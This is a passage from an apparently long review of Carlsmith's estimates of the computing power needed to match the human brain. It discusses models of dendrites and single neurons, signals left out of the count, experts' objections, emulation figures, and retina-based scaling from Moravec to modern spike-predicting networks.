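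Popular accounts often reduce the result to a number of artificial neurons per biological one. *Quanta Magazine* put it at about 1,000, and *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the team works, put it at 600 to 900. These numbers are a poor guide to computing power, because each unit in the seven-layer network has thousands of inputs. Michael London, one of the researchers, warned that needing 1,000 units to model a cell does not make the cell 1,000 times as complex.

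Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one. They published their data so that others could look for one. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously, and he was also wary of relying on a single result that was unpublished at the time and required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes.

To test more directly what a neuron can do, the researchers proposed teaching a real one a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do this. Carlsmith pointed out that predicting a system can take more computation than the system could ever be used to perform, as it does when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

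### The argument from the shape of dendrites

Amodei suggested a reason to expect modelling dendrites to require little extra computation. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up the inputs on part of the tree and applying a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Since the dendrites form a branching tree, there can't be more of these nonlinear steps than there are inputs.

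Carlsmith illustrated this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for an addition and 10 for a nonlinear function. A point neuron adds up all the inputs and applies one function, which takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. If the cell instead has 10 dendritic subunits with 100 inputs each, every subunit takes 100 + 10 FLOPs, and the cell body takes 10 to add up their outputs and 10 for its own function. The total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more, although this cell can compute things a point neuron cannot. Even with one subunit for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

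The example adds all 1,000 inputs at every step, but the synaptic budget includes only the spikes that arrive. If each input receives one spike per second, an average of one spike reaches the neuron in each one-millisecond step. A point neuron then needs 1 FLOP for the spike and 10 for the cell body, or 11 per step. A cell with 100 subunits that all update at every step needs 1 FLOP for the spike, 1,000 for the subunits' functions, 100 to add their outputs and 10 for the cell body, or 1,111 in total, which is about 100 times as many as the point neuron needs.

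For the whole brain, 1,111 FLOPs per millisecond per neuron comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. So by the tree argument, modelling dendrites takes far less than 10^21 FLOP/s, provided the nonlinear steps are simple and the branches exchange little information. Signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites make the second condition less likely to hold.

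Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed liked the argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was unconvinced by appeals to how little computation a small multilayer network needs to represent dendrites. He said many nonlinear effects become stronger when inputs arrive close together in time and place, so a model that does well on scattered inputs may be missing them. He also doubted that the detailed biophysical models neuroscientists generally use capture everything a neuron does. This doubt also applies to the network built by Beniaguev and colleagues, which could only be as realistic as the simulated cell it copied.

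Other evidence favoured simple models. Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a detailed model cell realistic input patterns and predicted more than 90% of its voltage by adding up all the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. Some channels in dendrites may also make a neuron more like a point neuron by boosting distant signals that would otherwise fade on the way to the cell body.

Neuroscientists have no consensus on how detailed a model of a neuron needs to be. Zador thought something like an integrate-and-fire model would be adequate, while Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, thought very simple models were unlikely to be enough. The popularity of simple models is only weak evidence that they are adequate, because a model can be popular for being easy to run and understand.

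Carlsmith concluded that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron was probably more than the brain's tasks require, so he used its 10^17 FLOP/s as his high estimate for firing decisions. His low estimate was 10^13 FLOP/s, and he took the Izhikevich model's 10^15 as a reasonable default. This range happens to be the same as the one for synapses. He considered dendritic computation probably the largest uncertainty in the range for firing decisions.

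### Smaller networks for the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) soon succeeded in the search that Beniaguev and colleagues had invited. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, they used the published data to match the simulated cell with a model that had about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A variant needed only about 8,000.

Much of the saving probably comes from keeping a memory of past inputs. A temporal convolutional network stores no such record, so it has to reprocess a long window of earlier inputs at every step. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries about 20 variables from one millisecond to the next, each fading at its own rate, and updates them with a small network. Spieler and colleagues found that the model needed 10 to 20 of these variables to fit the cell, many more than simple neuron models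 usually have.

In the smaller variant, the inputs on each stretch of dendrite are added together before the network processes them. This worked nearly as well as letting any input interact with any other, which supports Amodei's picture of branches that mostly add their inputs. But the variant then feeds all the branch sums into a shared layer where each can affect the others, which the tree argument rules out. The variant also performed worse when the researchers ignored which synapses were neighbours.

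Both the old network and the new ones use each parameter roughly once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, so the computation needed should fall by about the same factor as the number of parameters. On this rough estimate, 10^11 ELM neurons would take about 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 2×10^18 with the smaller variant. The latter figure is a thousandth of the one for the seven-layer network, but still more than 10 times Carlsmith's upper figure for firing decisions. If only cortical neurons need such a model, the smaller variant would take about 3×10^17 FLOP/s, not far above his range.

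The simplest models fit the same data poorly. An integrate-and-fire neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the cell reached an AUC of only 0.912, well below the 0.991 that counts as a good fit. This may be partly a fitting problem, since they suspected that the neuron's voltage never reached the threshold for a spike. However, a version of their own model that had one memory variable and simply added its inputs did little better, at 0.926.

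These results suggest that the 10^21 figure is a product of the first network's design, and that a faithful copy of this cell takes more than the 13 FLOPs per millisecond of the Izhikevich model. The detailed biophysical model looks even less necessary. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained artificial networks to replace such models because simulating whole circuits with them is so demanding.

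### Human dendrites

The simulated cell came from a rat, and human neurons may be harder to copy. In July 2026, a group that included Beniaguev, Segev and London published a comparison of the two species in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*, they used detailed digital models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and tested how well an artificial network of fixed size imitated each one.

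The researchers turned the network's errors into a score, the Functional Complexity Index. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where they share their trained networks, gives the formula as log10(1000(1 − AUC)) / log10(1000(1 − 0.9)). A cell that the network imitates with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, one with 0.99 scores 0.5, and one with 0.9 scores 1.

Human cells scored significantly higher than rat cells. The study's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes this mainly to the larger membrane area and different branching of human dendrites, and to denser and more strongly nonlinear NMDA receptors.

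This points towards a higher estimate, but the index can't be converted into an amount of computing power. The study used the same network for every cell, with three layers of 128 channels, so the index measures how much accuracy the network lost, not how much larger it would need to be to recover it. A small change to the network's design might recover the loss, as the ELM neuron did for the rat cell. Steigman's (2026) press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, gives telling cats from dogs as an example of what a single human neuron can compute. But the study used digital models of cells, and the test that Christiano doubted requires a living cell.

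Another comparison suggests a modest difference between the species. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human cell from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with about 14 for a rat cell. If each of the 25 spike sites counts as one subunit in Amodei's scheme, modelling a human neuron that receives one spike per millisecond takes about 290 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is within Carlsmith's range.

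The review also describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once. A single classic artificial neuron, which adds its inputs and applies a threshold, cannot compute this function, known as exclusive OR. But a program can compute it in a few operations, so matching a surprising ability in a neuron need not take much computing power.

Dendrites may also matter for reasons that have little to do with the computing power needed to model a neuron. *Of mice and men* (2025), a study that reconstructed part of the mouse and human cortex by computer, found that human neurons form more complex networks than mouse neurons even though they are packed much less densely. Neither the number nor the size of the cells explained this, and the researchers pointed to the architecture of the dendrites. A point-neuron model could include this effect just by having the right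 connections.

### What spike prediction can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from predicting the output of a single cell, and often that cell is a simulation. Grace Lindsay, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, told Quanta Magazine that Beniaguev's group compared one model with another. Nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs along with all of its outputs, so real neurons might be more complex than the simulated one.

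The choice of inputs can also determine whether a simple model succeeds. Simple models have done well in many experiments. Brette and Gerstner used an integrate-and-fire model with an added adaptation variable to predict 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. In living tissue, Gerstner and Naud reported that another simple model predicted about 60% of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 82% of those of another type of neuron. But in many such experiments, researchers inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Integrate-and-fire models can therefore succeed in these experiments and still fail on data where thousands of inputs arrive all over the dendritic tree.

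It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. If the brain uses only average firing rates, a model may lose nothing by getting the timing of every spike slightly wrong. Carlsmith guessed that rates are enough in many contexts but not all, partly because a real neuron's spikes vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. If so, many cells would not need the millisecond precision that Beniaguev and colleagues required. Consistent with this, *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of work on dendrites, notes that older studies of average firing rates had found a two-layer network sufficient to model a pyramidal cell.

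On the other hand, a high score can hide an important failure. Carlsmith compared this to predicting a conversation from statistics about common sounds, volume and whose turn it is to speak. Someone could predict a lot this way without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The important test is whether a model can take over the neuron's role in a task, but nobody knows what that role is for most neurons.

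### Circuits with a known task

Some small circuits allow a better test of neuron models. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that control the stomach's muscles. Single-compartment models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings for the cells and synapses give nearly the same result. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautioned that the real circuit moves smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do.

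A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to use its dendrites and cell body to multiply, add and compute logarithms. A computer could do this arithmetic directly, without simulating the dendrites.

Since the review, wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain have let researchers test simple neuron models on a much larger scale. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, connected according to such a map. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

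Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) also used simple neurons without detailed dendrites in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. They had not fitted the network to any recordings of neurons, but its activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies.

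Both results support the low end of the range. They suggest that much of the relevant information in these circuits is in the wiring, and that a crude model of each cell is enough to recover what the circuit does. But predicting which cells respond to sugar is much easier than matching spikes to the millisecond, and neither model had to learn new behaviour as a living fly does. A fly's neurons also have far fewer synapses than a human pyramidal cell, and simple models have done worst on large cells with many NMDA receptors.

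## Whether the neuron-level count is too low or too high

Carlsmith put the mechanistic method's overall result at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He had reached the same range separately for sending signals across synapses and for firing decisions, and his range for learning is the same except that it starts somewhat lower. Adding the three estimates gives about 3×10^13 to 3×10^17, but he considered the inputs too rough for a factor of three to matter.

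Carlsmith described his choices of low and high as "neither principled nor fully independent". The three budgets look alike partly because he built them by starting from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and asking which complications a margin of 10 or 100 times would cover. Their agreement therefore does not provide three independent pieces of evidence for one figure, and the range does not come with a probability that the true number lies inside it.

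The forecasting paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) presents Carlsmith's result as a range of roughly 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Both figures come from his overall conclusion, but he did not offer them as the ends of a range. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, so more than half of his probability lay at or below the number the paper treats as the minimum.

### Signals the count leaves out

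Brain cells also influence one another in ways that the count omits. A signal can be vital to behaviour and still take little computing power to model. Zador made this point about signals that reach many cells at once, which a program may be able to represent with a few numbers. Carlsmith therefore asked only whether each omitted signal would add much to an estimate that already includes synapses, firing and learning.

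He expected a signal to need less computing power if it is slow, is rare, or reaches groups of cells rather than one chosen cell, or if nobody has shown that it matters to a task. He acknowledged exceptions to these rules of thumb.

Neuropeptides fit the rules fairly well. They are large molecules that neurons release into the space between cells, where they drift to receptors that act slowly. Leng and Ludwig, whom Carlsmith cited, called them "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another, and estimated that a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle, or packet, of peptide. Even if every synapse released peptides, a program that used 400 FLOPs per vesicle would add about one FLOP per spike through synapse.

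This saving disappears if each vesicle reaches more than 400 cells and the program has to compute the effect on each one separately. Marblestone raised a similar worry in Open Philanthropy's notes. The cortex uses very many different neuropeptides, and they might interact in so many ways that modelling them takes a lot of computation, even though each acts slowly.

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Improved counts give about one glial cell per neuron in the whole brain and three per neuron in the cortex, rather than the ten that scientists long believed. Carlsmith thought that if an average glial cell took as much computation as an average neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total. By one estimate, a glial cell also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

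The best evidence that glia process information concerns astrocytes, star-shaped cells that make up perhaps 20% to 40% of glia. Mu and colleagues found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are having no effect, and then cause the fish to change its behaviour. Counting cells may understate the importance of astrocytes, because one astrocyte can touch far more synapses than a neuron has. But updating one astrocyte contact at every synapse ten times a second, roughly the speed of the fast responses Carlsmith cited, would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. This is still within the range.

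Gap junctions are harder to dismiss. These channels connect two cells directly and pass electrical signals in a fraction of a millisecond. Carlsmith set them aside mainly because neuroscientists think they are much less common than chemical synapses and play a smaller part in processing information. But Eliasmith told him that a modeller can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every timestep. With one-millisecond steps, a gap junction would update 1,000 times per second, while a chemical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. Gap junctions would therefore have to be more than 1,000 times rarer than synapses to take less computation in total.

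One gap junction per neuron, at one FLOP per update, adds 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the low end of the range. Reaching the high end would take 1,000 per neuron, as many as the lower estimates for chemical synapses. So gap junctions could easily make the low end too low, but they would make the high end too low only if each update takes many operations. Larson thought gap junctions might produce complicated, nearly chaotic behaviour, while Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because their response is roughly proportional to the input and has no delay. Modellers sometimes treat tightly coupled cells as a single neuron, which would reduce the computation.

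Active neurons also create electric fields that slightly change the voltage of their neighbours. The change is usually less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts below its threshold. Chiang and colleagues showed that a wave of activity can cross between two physically separated pieces of brain tissue this way, but nobody has established that the effect does anything useful in a living brain. The fields affect groups of cells rather than specific ones, which two experts took as a sign that modelling them would take little computing power. But Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a simulation might have to divide the space between cells into small volumes and calculate the field in each.

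Finally, axons can carry more than all-or-nothing spikes. Spikes can vary in height and length, voltage changes too small to cause a spike can alter how much neurotransmitter a cell releases, and some sensory and invertebrate neurons release it continuously. Carlsmith said he did not feel well informed about these graded signals. If they were widespread in the human brain, they would undermine the decision to count operations only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse each millisecond instead would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. But small voltage changes fade as they travel along the axon, and much of the evidence comes from tissue in a dish.

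Some neurons, such as cells in an owl's auditory system, can also detect differences of less than 10 microseconds in when a sound arrives. If every synapse in the human brain needed updating every 10 microseconds, the total would be 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought such precision might be rare, or might come from combining many less precise inputs.

His conclusion that the omitted gap junctions and graded signals add little depends mostly on neuroscientists treating them as secondary. He admitted that this attitude could come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

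### The neuroscientists' objections

Several of the people Carlsmith interviewed doubted that anyone could make a sound estimate. Some argued that cells are more complex than the usual models of them, and others argued that nobody yet knows enough to judge. The philosopher Rosa Cao questioned whether "the brain's computation" refers to any one thing.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019), Jonas argued that neurons are complex, saying he would not know how to build a reasonable simulation of one even with a billion transistors. He said dendrites might raise the computation by one to five orders of magnitude over a model that only adds up the neuron's inputs. He had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store, and if cells store it in molecules such as DNA, estimates would change by several orders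 of magnitude. Over 20 years, discoveries about how cells work had increased the complexity of the computation he could imagine in a single cell by several orders of magnitude.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), De Schutter explained why one should expect complexity. Evolution works through random mutations, most of which do harm. If every part of an organism had a unique function, a single mutation could make the whole system fail, so organisms need parts with overlapping functions. He thought that the brain works because it is so complicated, and that engineers who try to simplify it too early are likely to misunderstand it.

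This explanation does not clearly point to a higher FLOP/s figure. If parts overlap so that one can take over when another fails, a program on reliable hardware may not need all of them. Marblestone interpreted the crab stomach circuit this way. Gene activity in equivalent neurons varies a lot from crab to crab but is correlated within each animal, which suggests much of the molecular machinery helps the circuit find one of many settings that work. Once the circuit is in a given state, its fast computation is fairly easy to understand.

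Marder thought the overlap might also affect performance. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she described the hypothesis that neurons have many kinds of ion channel because this lets a circuit change smoothly between modes. An animal, for example, has to go from a walk to a run without falling over or ceasing to breathe. If a model has three kinds of channel where the real neuron has eight, its behaviour may jump where the real cell's would change gradually.

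Marder also disagreed with the idea that slow signals need little computation. Carlsmith had asked whether neuromodulators, which take hundreds of milliseconds to act, would add much. A common shortcut is to work out how the slow signals have changed the circuit, hold those changes fixed, and compute only the fast activity. Marder replied that slow and fast processes continually affect each other. Researchers separated the two partly because early computers could not handle both, and then came to believe they could be modelled separately. A modeller also cannot represent a neuromodulator by a single number for a fixed region, because it spreads further when a neuron releases more of it.

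Marder's point means a program can't ignore slow processes, but it may be able to update them less often than fast ones. If it can't, Carlsmith's range could be too low, as he acknowledged.

The claim that nobody yet knows enough, by contrast, gives no reason to expect a higher number rather than a lower one. De Schutter said scientists cannot yet place any limit on how much biological detail matters, and that many common simplifications amount to "the way we do things". Marder thought nobody can judge a simplified model of a circuit whose function is unknown. Jonas expected the error bars on any estimate to span about ten orders of magnitude.

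Jonas did not say where those error bars should be centred. If the centre were 10^15 FLOP/s, they would run from 10^10 to 10^20, so he could be right about the uncertainty without the answer exceeding 10^21. He also said that a piece of cortex might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task requires, in which case the count might be too high.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020), Larson co-founded OpenWorm, the project to simulate *C. elegans*, and read a draft of the review. He told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour. He thought scientists should plan on the highest, most conservative estimate until they know how much they can simplify. Marblestone did not think this failure meant the worm's neurons must be doing anything special. He thought the right settings for the model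 could simply be hard to find, and that all the worm really has to do is swim around and follow food.

Cao's objection would remain even if scientists had perfect data. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), she said there is no privileged description of the computations the brain performs. Many models could each reproduce some of its behaviour, with some degree of accuracy, in some circumstances. The processes a model needs depend on which inputs and outputs someone cares about and how closely the model must match them.

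Carlsmith largely avoided this problem by asking only what is enough for a set of tasks. Cao's point still applies to how the tasks are defined, though. Writing a working program within an hour has a fairly clear standard of success, but "any task the human brain can perform" does not, and a stricter standard may require a more detailed model. Cao did not expect a high figure. She thought a model of only the processes that matter for some set of cognitive tasks might need little computing power, although nobody has a reliable way to identify those processes.

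A later paper, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), likewise says that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". It uses 10^16 FLOP/s, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, as a convenient unit for comparing civilisations. It does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

### Ruling out a number and guessing one

Carlsmith answers the argument from ignorance about learning by saying that being unable to rule out a high requirement does not make it the best guess. The same answer applies to the other mechanisms. For example, neuroscientists can't rule out that astrocytes do a thousand times as much computation as neurons, but that alone is no reason to believe they do.

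The answer counters the inference from "we don't know" to "it must be far more". It gives less support to the claim that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely to be necessary, because that claim requires the possibilities nobody can exclude to have a combined probability below 10%, and one needs some positive reason to think them that unlikely. The physical limits that Carlsmith examined separately provide such a reason, whereas the mechanistic method provides mainly the success of simple models in a few circuits and the opinions of experts.

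He also considered the objection that the range could be too low for so many reasons that at least one of them is probably true. He replied that these possibilities are correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one is true. If synapses do sophisticated computation that no simple model can capture, dendrites probably do too. But correlation also means that if one possibility is true, several others probably are as well, and the range would then be too low by a large factor.

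Whether a high estimate is cautious depends on its use, though Larson's advice implies that the highest is always the cautious one. A high estimate is cautious for someone buying a computer to simulate a brain, who will fail if the machine is too small, but less so for someone worried that powerful AI might arrive early, because it makes AI seem further away. Carlsmith wanted a best guess with honest uncertainty, which can serve both purposes.

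Jonas also distrusted confident estimates because he had grown up with predictions that biology would soon be understood, and had then watched many problems turn out to be orders of magnitude harder than expected. He believed, too, that researchers are too quick to assume the brain does whatever is popular in machine learning. Carlsmith accepted that such a record justifies scepticism about the experts who favour simple models, but thought it only very indirect support for high estimates. A field can progress slowly because it is hard to find out what cells do, even if what they do is simple.

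### Groups of neurons and unnecessary detail

The count could also be too high, and Carlsmith found the arguments for this stronger. They start from the idea that performing the brain's tasks may not require modeling individual neurons and synapses.

A network of 1,000 neurons could in principle be active in an enormous number of independent ways. In recordings, the neurons tend to become more or less active together in a few patterns, so a much smaller set of variables describes most of their activity. Wärnberg and Kumar estimate that about 10 variables are enough for a local network of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists call such a restricted set of patterns a neural manifold. One possible explanation, suggested by Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, is that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable because a single neuron, unlike a digital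 computer, is too noisy to do it reliably.

Carlsmith thought that modeling groups of neurons instead of individual ones might lower the estimate a great deal, and said it was the first thing he would investigate with more time. He did not calculate a figure. As a rough calculation, suppose 10 variables stand in for each group of 1,000 neurons, and each variable depends on all 10. One update then takes about 100 multiplications and 100 additions. The brain has about 10^8 such groups, so updating them all every millisecond takes 2×10^13 FLOP/s, and every 10 milliseconds 2×10^12. This leaves out the connections between groups, which could easily require more computation than the groups themselves.

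The small number of variables may also partly reflect how scientists test animals. The tasks they give a rat are very simple, and Jonas noted that experimenters can control and observe only a few bits of input and output. A brain may use few patterns when choosing between two levers, even though it uses many more over a lifetime. Marblestone also suggested that the brain might need all its neurons and synapses to learn, but that a much smaller computation could then reproduce the result. Carlsmith's tasks include learning new tasks, so the smaller computation would not be enough for all of them.

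He used the V100 chip to show how counting at too fine a level can inflate an estimate. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand it might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

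Simulating a chip's parts has proved similarly inefficient in practice. Programmers simulated the individual transistors of the 6502, a microprocessor that originally ran at about 1 million cycles per second. On a computer running at about 1 billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at about 1,000. Carlsmith calculates this as a slowdown of about a millionfold, after adjusting for the faster computer.

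Jonas and Kording's study suggests that such overcounting is hard to correct. It applied neuroscience's methods to a simulated microprocessor, also a 6502, and they failed to explain how it worked. An investigator relying on those methods has no way to know that thousands of transistors work together on one piece of arithmetic, and so may see no option but to count transistors. A neuroscientist counting synapses could be overcounting for the same reason.

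Carlsmith did not reduce his estimate by 200,000, because the analogy gives no way to tell how many synapses take part in one useful operation. Cao's account of biology gives another reason for caution. Engineers design a digital chip so that all that matters about each transistor is whether its voltage is above or below a threshold, and they shield the chip from other physical influences. The brain has no such shielding and uses its biochemistry to compute. A computer would have to calculate the protein interactions that occur naturally in a cell. The brain may have no clear level below which details stop mattering. If so, counting synapses could even give too low a figure, as Carlsmith also acknowledged.

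Leaving out whole parts of the brain would reduce the estimate less. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, about 80% of the brain's total, and a few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual difficulties. But it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and probably less than 10% of its energy use, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it. In a study of 71 patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 for whom the researchers reported the change. Even if half the brain were enough, the estimate would fall by only a factor of two.

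A larger saving might come from avoiding the constraints on evolution. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit the instructions into a genome and keep energy use low, and it could never start again from scratch. Engineers face few of these restrictions, so much of what the brain does might be comparatively easy to do on a computer. Carlsmith could not quantify this. He also noted that he might favour the arguments for lower figures partly because it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

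### Why emulating a brain takes more

Much higher figures often come from work on brain emulation, which has a different aim. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

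Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer convincingly, but if you ask about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. Carlsmith's task-functional model only has to be a simulation in this sense, and it can simulate a generic brain rather than a particular person's. If it can do the tasks, it doesn't need to contain anything that corresponds to a neuron.

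The computing power needed for an emulation depends mainly on the chosen level of detail. Carlsmith collected these estimates for a human brain:

| What the program models | Source of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 |
| Molecules, in real time | Markram | 4×10^29 |
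| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 |

These numbers are very rough. The one for spiking neurons does not seem to match the method used in the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's chart. As Carlsmith reads it, that method would multiply 10^15 components by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 timesteps, giving 10^19. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, whose estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude. A working emulation would be enough to match the brain's performance, so each figure could serve as a sufficient amount, but each would include computation for copying biological processes that may contribute nothing to the task.

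Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. They say the importance of gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators, among other features, is poorly understood, though Carlsmith had judged all three unlikely to add much. They propose collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and then testing which details a faithful emulation needs. They also report that the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of connections between processors.

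Estimates for insects show how much requiring more realism can raise the figure. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) first multiplies a fruit fly's neuron count by synapses per neuron and firing rate, which gives 10^9 FLOP/s. It then calls simple integrate-and-fire neurons almost certainly not realistic enough and multiplies the result by 1.2 million to include computation inside neurons, reaching 1.2×10^15. This applies the factor to every spike through a synapse. A single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, so 125,000 neurons, about as many as Shiu and colleagues simulated, would take only 1.5×10^11 FLOP/s. Shiu's group used the simpler integrate-and-fire neurons and still made correct predictions.

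## Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's functional method scales up from a part of the nervous system whose job a machine can already approximate, which avoids the question of whether synapses and neurons are the right things to count. It multiplies the machine's computing power by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part, so if both numbers are ten times too high, the estimate is 100 times too high.

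Carlsmith applied the method to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and to the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister September 24 2019* (2019), Meister said that the retina's function is fairly unambiguous: it turns light into neural signals, does some initial processing and supplies all the brain's visual input. He did not expect neuroscientists to find a distinct role for each region deeper in the brain, because those regions are so interconnected. But the retina is also specialised, so it may be a poor sample of the brain.

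### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image, signalling differences in light across the patch or changes over time. In effect, it detects an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and Moravec took the retina to process about ten images per second:

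10^6 cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He chose ten images per second because people can't tell images apart at higher rates. They can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would raise the estimate fivefold.

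Moravec's estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about 1,000 neurons do together. He did not think it was enough to simulate the neurons individually, because it allows each one only 1,000 instructions per second, and a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His estimate therefore gives a figure for how much computing power is saved by modelling groups of neurons. Carlsmith thought this saving could be large but did not calculate it.

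Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 10^14 bytes. Computers had long offered about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, a ratio that would give the brain about 10^14 instructions per second. But he attributed the ratio to what buyers find convenient and listed machines that depart from it, so the match only weakly supports his estimate. In another essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

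The 10^9 estimate for the retina also leaves out some of what the retina does. The retina adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, responds ahead of a moving object to make up for its own delay, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

### Networks that predict spikes

For newer estimates, Carlsmith used two artificial neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. In the 2019 version of their work, its predictions correlated with the cells' real responses at more than 0.7. A retina's responses to the same scene on different occasions correlate at only about 0.8, so there was little room for improvement. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It captured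 about 80% of the variation that a model could in principle explain.

The neurobiologist Stephen Baccus, who worked on the salamander network, described how much computation it needs in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The input is a clip of 40 frames, each 50 × 50 pixels and lasting 10 milliseconds. The first layer applies eight filters at 36 × 36 positions. Each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels in all 40 frames, which takes 9,000 multiplications and as many additions at each position, or 1.87×10^8 FLOPs altogether. The second layer takes about 10^7 FLOPs, and the last layer, which predicts the response of one ganglion cell, takes about 11,000. The network repeats this every 10 milliseconds, so it needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

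The computation per cell falls as more cells share the network, because each extra cell adds work only in the last layer. With 2,500 cells, one for each pixel, the total rises to 2.24×10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith used this figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. With ten cells per network, as in a typical experiment, the retina would need 200 times as much. Carlsmith said he was unsure which number to choose.

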